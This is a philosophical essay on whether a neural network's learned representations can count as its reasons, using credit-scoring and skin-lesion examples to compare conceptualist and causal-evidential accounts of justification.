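# Can a model's learned representations be its reasons? Justification, concepts and explanation in neural networks

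## What is being asked when we ask for a model's reasons?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set by training rather than on rules written by a programmer. Banks use neural networks to score loan applicants, and doctors use them to sort photographs of moles. People affected by an output usually want to know the reason for it, and many systems now supply something that looks like one, such as a highlighted patch of the image or a sentence beginning with "because". Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether anything inside a network can be a reason in the sense in which a doctor has a reason for a diagnosis. The disagreement is partly about what goes on inside networks and partly a result of people using the word "reason" for several different things.

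### From an input to an output

In *Making AI Intelligible*, a book on what philosophical theories of meaning can contribute to AI, Cappelen and Dever (2021) explain how a neural network works with an imagined credit-scoring program called SmartCredit. When an applicant, Lucie, asks for a mortgage, the program receives a list of about 100,000 numbers describing her (income, late payments, Twitter followers and so on) and passes it through layers of "neurons", which are small mathematical functions. In a standard network, each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. For a whole layer, this is h′ = f(Wh + b), where h is the list of numbers coming in, W the table of weights, b the list of constants, f the fixed function and h′ the list going out. A layer's outputs for a particular input are its activations.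 The last layer gives the network's output, which for Lucie is a credit score of 550. An image classifier works the same way, but its inputs are the colour values of pixels.

SmartCredit has ten layers of 128 neurons, with about 150,000 weights between them. An algorithm sets these weights, not a person. The programmers take millions of old cases that human assessors have already scored, run each one through the network, and measure how far its output is from the human score. The algorithm then changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the outputs come close to the assessors' scores. Nobody decides what a number in the middle of the network stands for. When Lucie points to one of these numbers, 13,483, and asks what it has to do with her creditworthiness, the bank replies that it means nothing by itself.

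Many researchers think the bank gave up too early. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren 2026) describes a representation in machine learning as an internal encoding that a model can use to perform some operation. A network trained to classify images may develop early layers that detect edges and later layers that are sensitive to parts of objects, although its training data contained only pictures and labels. The encoding is often spread over many neurons. The activations of a 128-neuron layer are 128 numbers, which together specify a point in a 128-dimensional space, and a property of the input may correspond to a direction in that space. If v is a unit vector in that direction, v · h measures how far the activations h lie along it. One way to find such a direction is to collect images that show the property and a set of random images, then look for the direction that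 separates the activations of the two groups. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method for explaining classifiers in terms that people use, measures how sensitive a prediction is to such a direction.

The word "feature" is ambiguous here. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post by a philosopher of mind for interpretability researchers, collects passages in which the same papers use "feature" for both a thing inside the network (a curve detector, a direction) and a thing in the picture (a curve, a cat's whiskers). Philosophers distinguish these as the vehicle of a representation and its content. It is simplest to reserve "feature" for the property in the picture and "representation" for the internal state that carries information about it. The state must also play a part in producing the output, since a network can carry information that its later layers ignore.

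Philosophers require more than this before they grant that a state is about something. Landau and Keren retell a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a person's brain state occurs whenever she sees a dog, but also when she sees a horse in bad light. We cannot tell from correlation alone whether the state stands for dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or stands for dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light and is never mistaken. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske answered that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. On classical versions of that view, the function comes from evolution, and networks did not evolve. Nicholas Shea allows learning and feedback to supply it as well, so a trained network is at least a candidate for having such functions. The problem matters for reasons because a state that could never be mistaken could hardly give a model a reason, good or bad.

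### Three senses of "reason"

"Reason" can simply mean cause, as in "The reason the pipe burst is that the water in it froze", which doesn't imply that the pipe itself had a reason to burst. Every output of a neural network has a reason in this causal sense, namely the input, the weights and the arithmetic, which a complete printout of the calculation would show.

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action or a belief, whether or not it motivates anyone. A motivating reason is the consideration on which somebody actually acts or believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates how the two can differ with the case of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, but a corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because it will help her husband's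 low-sugar drinks company. Her motivating reason would then be the benefit to the company, not the reduction in obesity.

Othello is a harder case because his motivating reason for killing Desdemona, that she has been unfaithful, is false. The killing is explained by the fact that he believes she was unfaithful, which philosophers often list separately as an explanatory reason. Like the frozen pipe, it explains why something happened. The same distinction applies to a network. "The activations lay far along a certain direction" is a fact about the network that can explain an output, whereas "The border is irregular" is a claim about a mole, and could be a motivating reason if networks can have any.

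Philosophers disagree about whether a reason is a mental state or what that state represents. Donald Davidson and others took motivating reasons to be mental states, and on that view a representation might qualify if it is enough like a belief. This is now a minority position, because Othello deliberates about what Desdemona did, not about his own state of mind. On the more common view, the reason is the consideration, and the mental state gives the agent access to it. Asking whether a representation can be a reason is then shorthand for asking whether a model can give an output *for* the consideration that the state represents. The shorthand does little harm if one remembers what it stands for. Most of this literature concerns actions, while "malignant" looks more like a judgement. This difference matters little because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the same fact can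 favour both an action and an emotion, and an account of reasons should arguably cover beliefs too.

### An invented case

Suppose a program takes a close-up photograph of a mole and outputs "malignant" or "benign" with a one-line justification. For one photograph it prints "malignant", "because the border is irregular". The mole does have an irregular border, but there is also a ruler next to it in the picture. Researchers who examine the network find that its activations move along one direction when a border is irregular and along another when a ruler is in view. Suppose, too, that the doctors who took the training photographs tended to lay a ruler beside a mole when it worried them. The ruler would then have been a useful cue for predicting malignancy during training.

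The case is invented, but it resembles real ones. Dermatologists use a checklist called the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolving), and *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports a search inside a skin-lesion classifier for components that match it. The search found a component for regular borders, which the network used to recognise benign lesions. It also found a neuron, number 403, that encodes a measurement scale bar, and the network used it slightly more for "melanoma" than for the other classes. Rulers are common in skin-lesion images. *CAMEO* (2026), a proposal for fairer diagnosis of skin conditions, describes one that recurs in the upper right corner of images in a widely used dataset. It also cites an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues in which classifiers stayed accurate after the experimenters removed the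 lesion from the images, so the classifiers were not relying on the lesion's border.

### Three questions about the same output

Someone who asks for the reason behind "malignant" may want to know whether the verdict is well supported. This is a question about normative reasons, and it can be answered without examining the network's internals. For example, a dermatologist can confirm from the photograph that the mole's border is irregular, which she knows is a sign of melanoma. (A biopsy tests whether the verdict is *true*, which is a separate question because a well-supported verdict can be false.) Where doctors measure mostly the moles that worry them, a ruler in the photograph is also indirectly some evidence of cancer, even though it isn't a symptom, because it suggests that a doctor was worried. It isn't evidence in a clinic where nurses put a ruler in every photograph.

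Or the person may want to know whether the model gave the verdict *because of* what supports it. Philosophers call the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it basing, and having a good reason available does not guarantee it. A person can know two reasons for vacuuming early in the morning, that she will have no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and act on only one of them. Similarly, the lesion model's output may depend on the border, on the ruler, on both, or on something the researchers have not found. The printed line does not settle which, because a "justification" in AI research is often not meant to describe the process. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a survey that says a justification shows what makes a decision good and need not describe the process that led to it. In this sense, "because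 the border is irregular" could be an excellent justification of an output that came entirely from the ruler. It would be sound but unfaithful, since faithfulness is how closely a stated explanation matches the process behind the output.

To find out what an output depends on, one has to change something and observe the effect. *From What to How* (2025) did this with a melanoma classifier. Altering the red colouring in the test images lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%, so red evidently made the classifier more likely to answer "not melanoma". An intervention in the stricter sense would change the classifier's internal state instead of the images. One would remove the activation along the border direction, leave the ruler direction alone, and check whether the output is still "malignant". Finding a direction that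 matches a medical concept is not enough to show that the output depends on it. According to *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026), TCAV-style tests do not show whether a method recovers the clinical structures that a classifier uses. The study therefore tested such methods on classifiers trained to detect a single known concept, where the right answer is available in advance.

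A perfect intervention can show that the border representation made the difference to the output, but that does not by itself establish that the border was the model's reason rather than just another cause, like the ice in the pipe. The main dispute is over what else, if anything, is needed to establish this.

A third person, perhaps the patient's doctor, may only want to know whether she is justified in relying on the output, which depends on her situation as well as on the model. Cappelen and Dever present a hard-headed view of this through Alfred, a character who builds AI systems and thinks philosophers have nothing to tell him. Alfred holds that a bank should take a credit score into account simply because it comes from highly reliable software, and that talk of what the number means is loose talk. A doctor could take the same view and never ask about borders. But reliability on past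 cases may not carry over to new ones. If the outputs follow some other property that happened to coincide with the target during training, past accuracy gives little reason to expect the match to continue. Cappelen and Dever offer this as a difficulty rather than a refutation. In the ruler example, the doctor in the clinic that measures every mole would be wrong to rely on the model, and she could not learn this from its record elsewhere.

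Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that she cannot take the model's word for it as she would take a colleague's. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats asserting something as an action whose quality the speaker can be held responsible for. Machines, they argue, are not responsible for their outputs and so do not give testimony. If they are right, her trust is not necessarily misplaced, but it has to rest on evidence about the program, as it would with a thermometer, and on the people who vouch for it.

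### Two rival answers

Suppose the intervention has come out well, and the border representation really does drive the verdict. Is the irregular border now the model's reason?

One answer is conceptualism, the view that only states with conceptual content can be reasons for belief. Such states consist of reusable parts that recombine across thoughts and stand in relations of inference. Someone with the concept of an irregular border can apply it to a coastline, deny it of the next mole, and see that "the border is irregular" conflicts with "the outline is a smooth oval". Conceptualism's supporters argue that a state outside these relations cannot bear on what to conclude. If the border direction only pushes up one score, then on this view it is a useful cause of the output but not a reason for which the model judged as it did. The same applies to the ruler direction. Whether a network can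 have reasons would then depend on how its representations combine, which experiments can partly settle.

The rival answer is that causal and evidential links are enough to make a representation a reason. Irregular borders cause the representation, the representation makes it more probable that an irregular border is present, and the output depends on the representation. It doesn't have to recombine with other representations. This is a form of nonconceptualism, and it would allow many creatures, as well as machines, to have reasons. Some philosophers already hold that animals and young children act for reasons without much conceptual sophistication. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) makes a technical proposal in a similar spirit, treating single neurons as reasons that count for or against propositions with a measurable strength. In a network that reads handwritten digits,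 a neuron might support the proposition that the image shows a 3 with strength 2.36. On the causal-evidential answer, the ruler representation may also be a reason, though a poor one, whereas on the conceptualist answer the model may have had no reason at all.

Both answers assume that the internal state is about borders. Cappelen and Dever write, "Without content, there are no reasons", and add that we can't find content by inspecting a network's computations. Content comes from the history of training and use, much as the meaning of a person's words comes from outside the wiring of her brain. People gave and asked for reasons long before anyone knew about neurons. This is a good reason not to expect a diagram of weights to settle everything, but the network's internals are still relevant to whether the border or the ruler produced the verdict.

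### What hangs on it

Lucie wants to know what she could change before applying again, and she wants some assurance that the refusal was not arbitrary, rather than a printout of 150,000 weights. Cappelen and Dever hold that she is entitled to a justifying reason, and that it is not enough to tell her that a reliable but incomprehensible algorithm made the decision. They connect this with the European Union's data protection regulation of 2018, which they read as creating a right to explanation. In their other, more serious example, Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence in part because, according to the judge, a program called COMPAS rated him a high risk to reoffend.

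How such a person can usefully reply depends on which answer is right. If a model's representations can be its reasons, the patient with the irregular mole can contest the verdict much as she would contest a doctor's, by saying that the border is smoother than it looks in that light, or that it counts for less in a mole that has not changed for thirty years. Her objection addresses the ground on which the model reached its verdict. If the representations are only causes, the same objection may still show that the verdict is badly supported, but the program has made no judgement for it to correct. She would then do better to challenge the program as she would a faulty instrument, by asking which photographs the developers trained it on, how often it errs on skin like hers, and what happens to the output when somebody takes the ruler away. The printed "because" would be a label, so she would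 have to question the people who decided to put it there.

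## Must a state have conceptual content before it can be a reason?

Conceptualists deny that a border direction that only raises one score could be the lesion model's reason for "malignant". Their argument comes from an older debate about human perception. When someone sees a yellow cup, light strikes her eyes, nerves fire, and she comes to believe that the cup is yellow. Philosophers asked how her experience of the cup could give her a reason for the belief, and not merely cause it as freezing water bursts a pipe.

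### From Sellars to McDowell

Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, a set of lectures that he gave in London in 1956, attacked sense-datum theories, according to which our knowledge of the world rests on a direct awareness of things like patches of colour. He thought that the classical versions combined three claims that cannot all be true:

- Anyone who senses a red patch thereby knows, without inferring it, that the patch is red.
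- Nobody has to learn to sense patches of colour.
- People do have to learn to know that something is red, or that it is anything else.

If sensing needs no learning and is already a kind of knowledge, then some knowledge of what things are like needs no learning, and the last claim is false. One way to avoid the contradiction is to give up the first claim. Sensing a red patch may then be necessary for knowing that it is red, but it isn't itself knowledge. Sellars did not object to sensations understood this way. He says a baby can have a sensation of a red triangle without even seeming to see that anything is red and triangular. He objected to philosophers treating a state that belongs in a scientific explanation of how experiences come about as the evidence for everything else we believe.

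Sellars called this sort of mistake the Myth of the Given. *Sellars and the Space of Reasons* (McDowell, 2018) describes one form of the myth as the belief in a layer of facts that people can know without inference and without knowing anything else, and that ultimately settle all other factual disputes. Sellars agreed that we can see that a tie is green without inference, but only if we know something about how lighting affects the look of colours. Even this knowledge therefore depends on other knowledge. On his view, to call a state knowledge is to place it in the "logical space of reasons", where people defend their claims or could do so if asked. Sellars held that we acquire concepts by learning a language, so the people in this space are speakers.

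Donald Davidson also thought that raw experience could not justify anything. He claims that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief" (quoted in Pietroski 1996, a critical notice of John McDowell's *Mind and World*). On this view, the look of the cup causes the belief that it is yellow, but only other beliefs can justify that belief.

McDowell could not accept this, because it means that nothing outside our beliefs bears on them rationally. In *Mind and World* (1994) he compares experience to a tribunal that our thinking has to answer to. But he also rejected a return to the Given, relying on a distinction between justification and exculpation. If somebody shoves a man into a flower bed, the man isn't to blame for crushing the tulips, but he had no reason to crush them. Similarly, if a bare sensory impact makes someone believe that the cup is yellow, she isn't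 to blame for believing it, but that doesn't show that she is justified.

McDowell's solution is that the concepts a person would use in judging that a cup is yellow are already involved when it looks yellow to her. She doesn't choose to apply them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines still look unequal to a person who knows they are equal, so an experience can present things one way while the perceiver judges otherwise. McDowell thinks an experience can support a judgement because it has the same kind of content.

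Bill Brewer defended a similar view. In *Perception and reason* (1999), he argues that we can have beliefs about a mind-independent world only if experiences provide reasons for beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), he also argues in a 2005 paper that conceptual content explains how a perceiver can appreciate her experience as a reason, since nobody can have an experience with such content without grasping how it bears on her other thoughts.

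### The argument in steps

Neither McDowell nor Brewer sets the argument out in exactly this form, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. Experiences give people reasons for beliefs about the world.
2. A state gives someone a reason for a belief only if it supports the belief, by implying it or making it more probable. Causing the belief is not enough.
3. The state gives *her* a reason only if she can examine that support for herself.
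4. She can examine the support only if the state already has conceptual content, as her judgements do.
5. So any state that gives someone a reason for a belief has conceptual content (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. So experiences have conceptual content (from 1 and 5).

The step from "gives a reason" to "has conceptual content" is at line 4 and depends on line 3. Line 2 isn't enough by itself, although McDowell may seem to suggest it is when he writes that we can only understand support as a relation "within the space of concepts". According to Gersel, Thybo Jensen and Thaning (2017), in *McDowell’s New Conceptualism and the Difference between Chickens, Colours and Cardinals*, he concedes that nonconceptual experiences can have implications. If an experience is accurate only when the grass is green, its accuracy guarantees that the grass is green, whatever kind of content it has. McDowell's objection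 is that the person having the experience would be unable to tell, from her own point of view, that it was suitably related to her judgement.

### Objections to the premises

Davidson rejects line 1, that experiences give reasons, and can accept the other lines. Byrne (2013), in *Perception and conceptual content*, also doubts line 1. Unusually for a critic, he is a conceptualist himself. He thinks McDowell's and Brewer's argument from reasons is faulty, offers a simpler case for the same conclusion, and then gives grounds for denying, on one natural reading, that experiences justify beliefs. Someone who denies line 1 can avoid the conclusion about experience, but this doesn't affect line 5, which is about any state that gives a reason and is the line that matters for a network.

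Heck accepts that experiences give reasons for beliefs and that causing a belief is not enough to justify it. In *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, Heck considers a simple account of how seeing that a cup is yellow justifies believing it, on which the perceiver takes the content of her experience directly into her belief. Heck calls this the importation model. If it were right, any part of an experience for which she lacks a concept could play no role in her reasons. Heck would rather give up the assumption that every state that figures in reasoning is conceptual, and holds that a perception without conceptual content can stand in a rational relation to a belief that has it. In *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"*, Heck (2000) argues that one version of this view escapes McDowell's objections.

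Jerry Fodor suspected that Heck was confusing the justification of a claim with the justification of a person for making it. Heck replies that Fodor has confused the cup's looking yellow with the belief that it looks yellow. That belief cannot be the perceiver's reason for thinking the cup yellow, but the look itself could still be. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but McDowell never denied that a nonconceptual state could imply a judgement or make it probable. The dispute is about whether the perceiver has to recognise this support, and what she needs in order to recognise it.

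Line 3 says that she must be able to examine it. Cahen (2010), in *Perception and Nonconceptual Apprehension*, describes a sergeant leading his platoon through Mosul who feels uneasy and orders his soldiers to halt. Moments later, a bomb goes off in a nearby car. The sergeant can say only that "something just seemed off", yet his accuracy in such decisions is well above chance. Cahen uses cases like this to argue that people can have reasons they can't articulate. He still requires the reason to count from the person's own point of view, so he distinguishes what it is reasonable for her to do from what she finds reasonable. But someone who knows nothing about volcanoes can take the sight of an eruption as a reason to flee.

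McDowell's essay on Sellars suggests how he would answer. He says that an animal fleeing from danger responds to something that is a reason for fleeing, but doesn't respond to it *as* a reason. To do that, it would have to step back from its inclination to flee and ask whether it should, and McDowell thinks that only language makes this possible. The sergeant can speak, so he could at least ask himself whether to trust his unease. McDowell is willing to say that animals have beliefs and knowledge, and he considers it a terminological choice whether to reserve the word "conceptual" for language users. He insists only that there is a real difference between creatures that can step back and those that can't. This makes line 3 a claim about reasons in a strict sense. Someone who says that the animal has a reason to flee could reject line 3 without disagreeing with McDowell about anything the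 animal does.

Christopher Peacocke disputes line 4, that the perceiver can examine the support only if the experience already has conceptual content. *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?* (Peacocke 2001) defends the view that perceptual experience has nonconceptual content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peacocke holds that the concept *square* is partly defined by its link to a nonconceptual way of representing squares. So when a tile looks that way to someone and she takes her experience at face value, her judgement that it is square is rational, and the way it looks is her reason for making it. She can also reflect on this support by asking whether the way the tile looks is a reason to judge as she does.

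McDowell had already objected in *Mind and World* that an ordinary perceiver doesn't possess the theoretical vocabulary in which Peacocke describes nonconceptual contents. If she learned it, she could infer from a description of her experience that the tile is square, but she would then not simply be seeing that it is. Brewer adds that Peacocke cannot explain how the perceiver recognizes her experience as a reason without relying on a form of foundationalism, roughly the view that some beliefs need no support from others. People do seem able to ask Peacocke's question about the look of the tile without any theory, but someone who asks it is now thinking *about* her experience. Heck, who otherwise sides with Peacocke about content, agrees with McDowell that this can't be how experience generally enters our reasoning, because it is too close to the old sense-datum theories.

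Nonconceptualists also appeal to learning. If a child acquires the concept *red* by seeing red things, she must be able to see them before she has the concept. This is a good argument that some experiences lack conceptual content, but it does not show that those experiences give her reasons. McDowell could say that her experiences begin to give her reasons when she learns to use the word "red".

In *Perceptual reasons*, Philippe Chuard argues that Brewer fails to motivate the premises of his 1999 argument, and that an opponent of conceptualism could accept them without accepting the conclusion. The numbered version has a gap of this kind at line 4. If a person needs the concept *yellow* to recognise that the look of the cup supports her belief, she must have the concept when she recognises this, but it doesn't follow that the look of the cup contained the concept beforehand. Chuard also asks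 whether Brewer's conclusion would support conceptualism, the claim that the content of experience is *wholly* conceptual. An argument from reasons can apply only to the parts of an experience that give reasons, and Heck notes that even the importation model is compatible with experience having some nonconceptual content that gives none.

### A kind of state or a kind of content

"Conceptual" can describe either a state or its content, and Heck introduced the distinction because arguments about perception often slide from one to the other. On the state view, perception is nonconceptual because a person can be in a perceptual state without having the concepts needed to say what it represents. On the content view, perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content. The state view doesn't imply the content view, because a person could lack those concepts even if the perception had the same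 kind of content as a belief.

The best-known argument for nonconceptual content is about colour. Most people can see that two paint chips, red27 and red29, are slightly different shades, although they have no concept of either shade and would call both "red". McDowell answers that a perceiver can form a concept on the spot by thinking "*that* shade". His critics reply that a real concept must be usable again once the chip has gone, and people can tell apart many more shades side by side than they can recognise a moment later. Even if the critics are right, they have shown only that someone can see a shade without having a concept of it, which is the state view. The argument that babies and animals perceive much as we do but lack our concepts also supports only the state view. McDowell's answer doesn't establish conceptualism either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.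 It shows at most that perceivers *have* the concepts, whereas a conceptualist has to show that they could not see the shade without them.

The distinction matters to whether a state can be a reason, because someone who holds only the state view can say that seeing and believing have the same content. She can then use the importation model without having to explain how one kind of content supports another. McDowell's argument is therefore a threat only to the content view.

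It is less clear what a difference in content would amount to. Heck approaches this by asking why we treat the contents of beliefs as having parts at all. Giving every possible belief its own number would distinguish the beliefs, but it would not help to explain why someone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can typically also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. Gareth Evans, who brought the notion of nonconceptual content into this debate, called this pattern the generality constraint. The pattern makes sense if the person has one ability to think of *a* and another to think of things as G, and can combine the two. On this approach, we ascribe structured content to a state when doing so helps to explain what the thinker can and can't think. We can ask whether ascribing structured content to a network's representations helps in the same way.

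Some philosophers think that the two views are either both true or both false. José Luis Bermúdez asks why believing something should require concepts when perceiving it doesn't, if the two have the same kind of content. In her post *Yes, We Can*, Eva Schmidt argues that the important question is whether a person has to *exercise* her concepts to be in a state, not whether she possesses them. Mary Jane, for example, doesn't know that her neighbour Peter Parker is Spiderman. She believes that her neighbour is Peter Parker and that Spiderman is a superhero, but this doesn't justify her in inferring that her neighbour is a superhero. To capture this, we have to describe her beliefs in terms as fine-grained as the concepts she exercises. If perceiving doesn't require her to exercise all the relevant concepts, we don't have this reason to describe her perceptions in the same way, and Schmidt concludes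 that they have a different kind of content. If her argument works, the argument about paint chips may be relevant to content after all, provided that seeing a shade doesn't involve exercising a concept of it. But Schmidt's argument relies on inferences that a person makes, and on an interest in which of her beliefs they justify.

### McDowell changes his mind

Two people are looking at a red bird. One is a skilled birdwatcher, who knows at once that it is a cardinal, and the other doesn't have the concept *cardinal*. On the view in McDowell's *Mind and World*, the birdwatcher's experience must contain the concept, because otherwise it could not give her this knowledge without an inference, so the two people have different experiences. In a later essay, "Avoiding the Myth of the Given", McDowell decided that their experiences could be alike in all relevant respects. On this later view, the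 birdwatcher has an ability to recognise cardinals, which she applies to what they both see, still without making an inference.

Gersel and colleagues argue that this small concession undermines the original argument. In *Mind and World*, a perceiver examines her reason by comparing the content of her experience with the content of her judgement to see whether the second follows from the first. They call this the Comparison Model. It doesn't work for the birdwatcher. She sees, say, that the bird is red and has a certain shape, but it doesn't follow that the bird is a cardinal. It might follow if she added that no other bird in North America looks like that, but she can't see this, and if she used it as a premise she would be making an inference. So she has a good reason for her judgement even though she can't compare the two contents in the required way. Line 4 depends on such a comparison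 always being available when we know something just by looking.

McDowell also gave up the idea that an experience has the form of a proposition. He now says an experience presents someone with an object, such as a red rectangular thing in front of her, rather than the fact that there is one. Gersel and colleagues think this change is much less damaging, because a perceiver can still tell that the object's looking red matches her judgement that it is red.

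Gersel and colleagues replace the Comparison Model with what they call the Authority Model, which draws on an idea from McDowell's reading of Sellars. Someone who asks whether she is entitled to say that a tie is green may check whether she is in a position to judge colours. She can say that the light is good and that she knows green when she sees it. The model fits the birdwatcher, who can say that she knows a cardinal when she sees one, and it meets McDowell's demand that people be able to vouch for their own judgements. But it does not rely on the claim that experience has conceptual content. Gersel and colleagues see no obvious reason why it should not also cover judgements about colour and shape. If it does, McDowell would need a new argument for conceptualism. He could keep line 3 in some form, but he would have lost his support for line 4.

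Brewer moved further from the original position. In *Perception and Content*, he claims to find a "fatal obstacle" to any view that characterises experience by its representational content, whether conceptual or not.

### The argument applied to the lesion model

These arguments are about people, and Sellars, McDowell and Brewer don't apply them to image classifiers in these works. Doing so is an extrapolation from their premises. Suppose again that an intervention has confirmed that the border representation drives the output "malignant".

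Line 1 has to change, because nobody has shown that the lesion model has experiences. The corresponding claim is that the border representation gives the model a reason for its output, which is what is in dispute. Brewer could defend the claim about people by arguing that they would otherwise have no beliefs about the world. That argument applies to the model only if the model has beliefs, which we can't assume. Lines 2, 3 and 4 are still useful as conditions that the border representation would have to meet.

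Line 2, the demand for support, concerns only content. If the border representation stands for an irregular border, it meets this condition because an irregular border makes melanoma more probable, whether or not anyone notices. A network can therefore meet the condition without being able to reflect. The ruler representation can also meet it in clinics where a ruler is some evidence of cancer. The intervention doesn't show that the condition holds, but doctors could establish that it does from what they know about moles.

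Line 3 presupposes a subject who can reflect on her beliefs and revise them. The lesion model has no stage at which it could assess whether an irregular border is a good ground for the verdict, or withhold the verdict if it isn't. If a dermatologist discovers that rulers are worthless as evidence in her clinic, she can't point this out to the model, so engineers would have to retrain it on different photographs.

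In Pietroski's example, Holmes and Watson observe the same scene, and at first only Holmes judges that a snake killed the victim. Watson changes his mind once he sees Holmes's reasons. Retraining would also replace a bad verdict with a better one, but the model would never have seen why the old verdict was bad. If line 3 is true, the lesion model has no reasons however well its representations recombine, so conceptual structure might be necessary for having reasons but would not be sufficient.

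Weakening line 3 doesn't help much. Cahen requires only that a perceiver find something reasonable, but that still requires someone who can find things reasonable. McDowell's fleeing animal doesn't step back to consider whether it should flee, but it has desires and some awareness of its situation, and running away makes sense in the light of them. The lesion model's developers want to detect cancer, but the model has no obvious goal of its own that the output "malignant" would serve. The Authority Model doesn't help either, because it requires the judge to know that she is good at judging this sort of thing. The people who tested the lesion model may know that it is good at judging lesions, and Robert Brandom would let someone else vouch for a judgement in this way, but McDowell would not.

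A program that can discuss its verdict is a harder case. It might print "On reflection, the ruler is no evidence" and change its answer to "benign". Whether this is really stepping back depends partly on whether the printed reflection contributed to the change.

Line 4 is partly about content and partly about a subject. Researchers could investigate whether the border representation consists of reusable parts without deciding whether the network can reflect. But the argument for *requiring* such parts was that a thinker has to compare her reason with her judgement. If nobody makes that comparison, the requirement loses its justification. A conceptualist therefore can't dismiss line 3 as irrelevant to machines and still use line 4 to test them.

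She might instead compare the border representation to an early stage of human vision. In David Marr's theory, some visual states register zero-crossings, which mark sharp changes of brightness in an image. These states represent something, although most perceivers have no concept of a zero-crossing and their beliefs don't affect the process. McDowell allows psychologists to speak of nonconceptual content here, provided that they treat it as a cause of experience and not as a justification for it. If the comparison holds, the lesion model could have many genuine representations and still have no reasons. But human vision belongs to a person who has experiences and makes judgements, and McDowell contrasts that person's reasons with the workings of their visual system. Unless the lesion model has something that corresponds to the person, the comparison doesn't show what would have to be added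 to a representation to make it a reason.

Judging networks by the structure of their representations alone requires a different argument, and Heck's remarks about belief suggest how it might begin. Suppose a network can represent a mole with an irregular border and a coast with a smooth outline. If it can also represent a mole with a smooth border and a coast with an irregular outline, structured content might be the best explanation of the pattern. This would be evidence that the network has something like concepts, but it would not show that the network gives its outputs for reasons. Heck's argument is about what explains a pattern of abilities, and a representation could fit that pattern without supporting any output.

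## Can causal and evidential links make a representation a reason?

The conceptualist argument is about what a thinker must be able to do with a state before it can give her a reason. Its opponents start from how the state is connected to the world, and they don't think it matters whether anyone can examine the support it provides. An account of this kind can draw on Fred Dretske's theory of information, Alvin Goldman's theory of justified belief, and Cappelen and Dever's work on content. These philosophers developed their ideas for different purposes, so the ideas don't fit together perfectly.

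### Information, reliability and content

Dretske (1983), in *Knowledge and the flow of information*, describes knowledge as belief that information produces. According to *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, he defined information by conditional probability. A signal carries the information that something is F if the probability that it is F is exactly 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. So if a doorbell rings only when somebody presses the button, its ringing carries the information that somebody is pressing it. In Jaeger's (2004) fuller statement of the account, a person knows that something is F if and only if she believes that it is and the information that it is F causes or sustains her belief. She can therefore know it without being able to defend her belief.

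If the lesion model's border direction is active only when a border is irregular, its activity carries the information that the border is irregular. It doesn't carry the information that the mole is malignant, because many moles with irregular borders are harmless. Directions in real networks are probably seldom exact enough to carry even the information about borders. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought Dretske was wrong to require a probability of 1, but didn't think this was fatal to Dretske's general plan. Someone who wants to count representations as reasons can agree with Suppes and require only that the signal make the feature more probable.

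With probabilities of 1, a signal that guarantees B also guarantees whatever B guarantees. Under the relaxed definition, which allows lower probabilities, a signal can support B without supporting what B supports. Suppose that the border direction responds mostly to the ragged outline of a common, harmless kind of growth. Its activity would then make an irregular border more probable and cancer less probable, even though irregular borders in general are a sign of cancer. Researchers therefore need to check how the direction's activity is related to malignancy itself.

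In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) wanted to explain why we ordinarily count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified. His answer became known as process reliabilism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives its simplest form, in which a belief is justified if and only if it was formed by a reliable process, roughly one that produces mostly true beliefs. A child who sees a dog in good light is justified in believing that a dog is there, although she has never thought about how well her eyes work. Goldman's theory is about beliefs, so applying it to the lesion model means treating the output "malignant" as if it were a belief.

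Neither information nor reliability determines what a state is about. Cappelen and Dever trace content to a system's history and use, and compare it to the value of money. Examining the threads of a dollar bill would never reveal what makes it valuable, because its value depends on how people use it. They also imagine a programmer changing SkinVision, a program that assesses moles, to display "Subject is guilty of second degree murder". Even Alfred, their sceptic, agrees that this would not turn it into legal software, because its training shaped it to detect something about moles.

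Put together, these ideas suggest that an irregular border is the lesion model's reason for "malignant" if four conditions hold:

1. Irregular borders cause the border direction to become active.
2. Its activity makes an irregular border more probable, and malignancy too.
3. Its history and use make it a representation of irregular borders, and not of something else.
4. The output depends on it.

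### A thousand lesions

Researchers can test the evidential condition by counting. Suppose they run the model on 1,000 lesions, of which 100 are malignant, and the border direction is active on 80 of the malignant lesions and 90 of the 900 benign ones. The probability of malignancy is 10% overall, but it is 47% when the direction is active (80 of 170 lesions) and about 2% when it is inactive (20 of 830). The likelihood ratio gives the same result for active cases. The direction is active on 80% of malignant lesions and 10% of benign ones, so the ratio is 8, and multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 9 by 8 gives odds of 8 to 9, or 47%.

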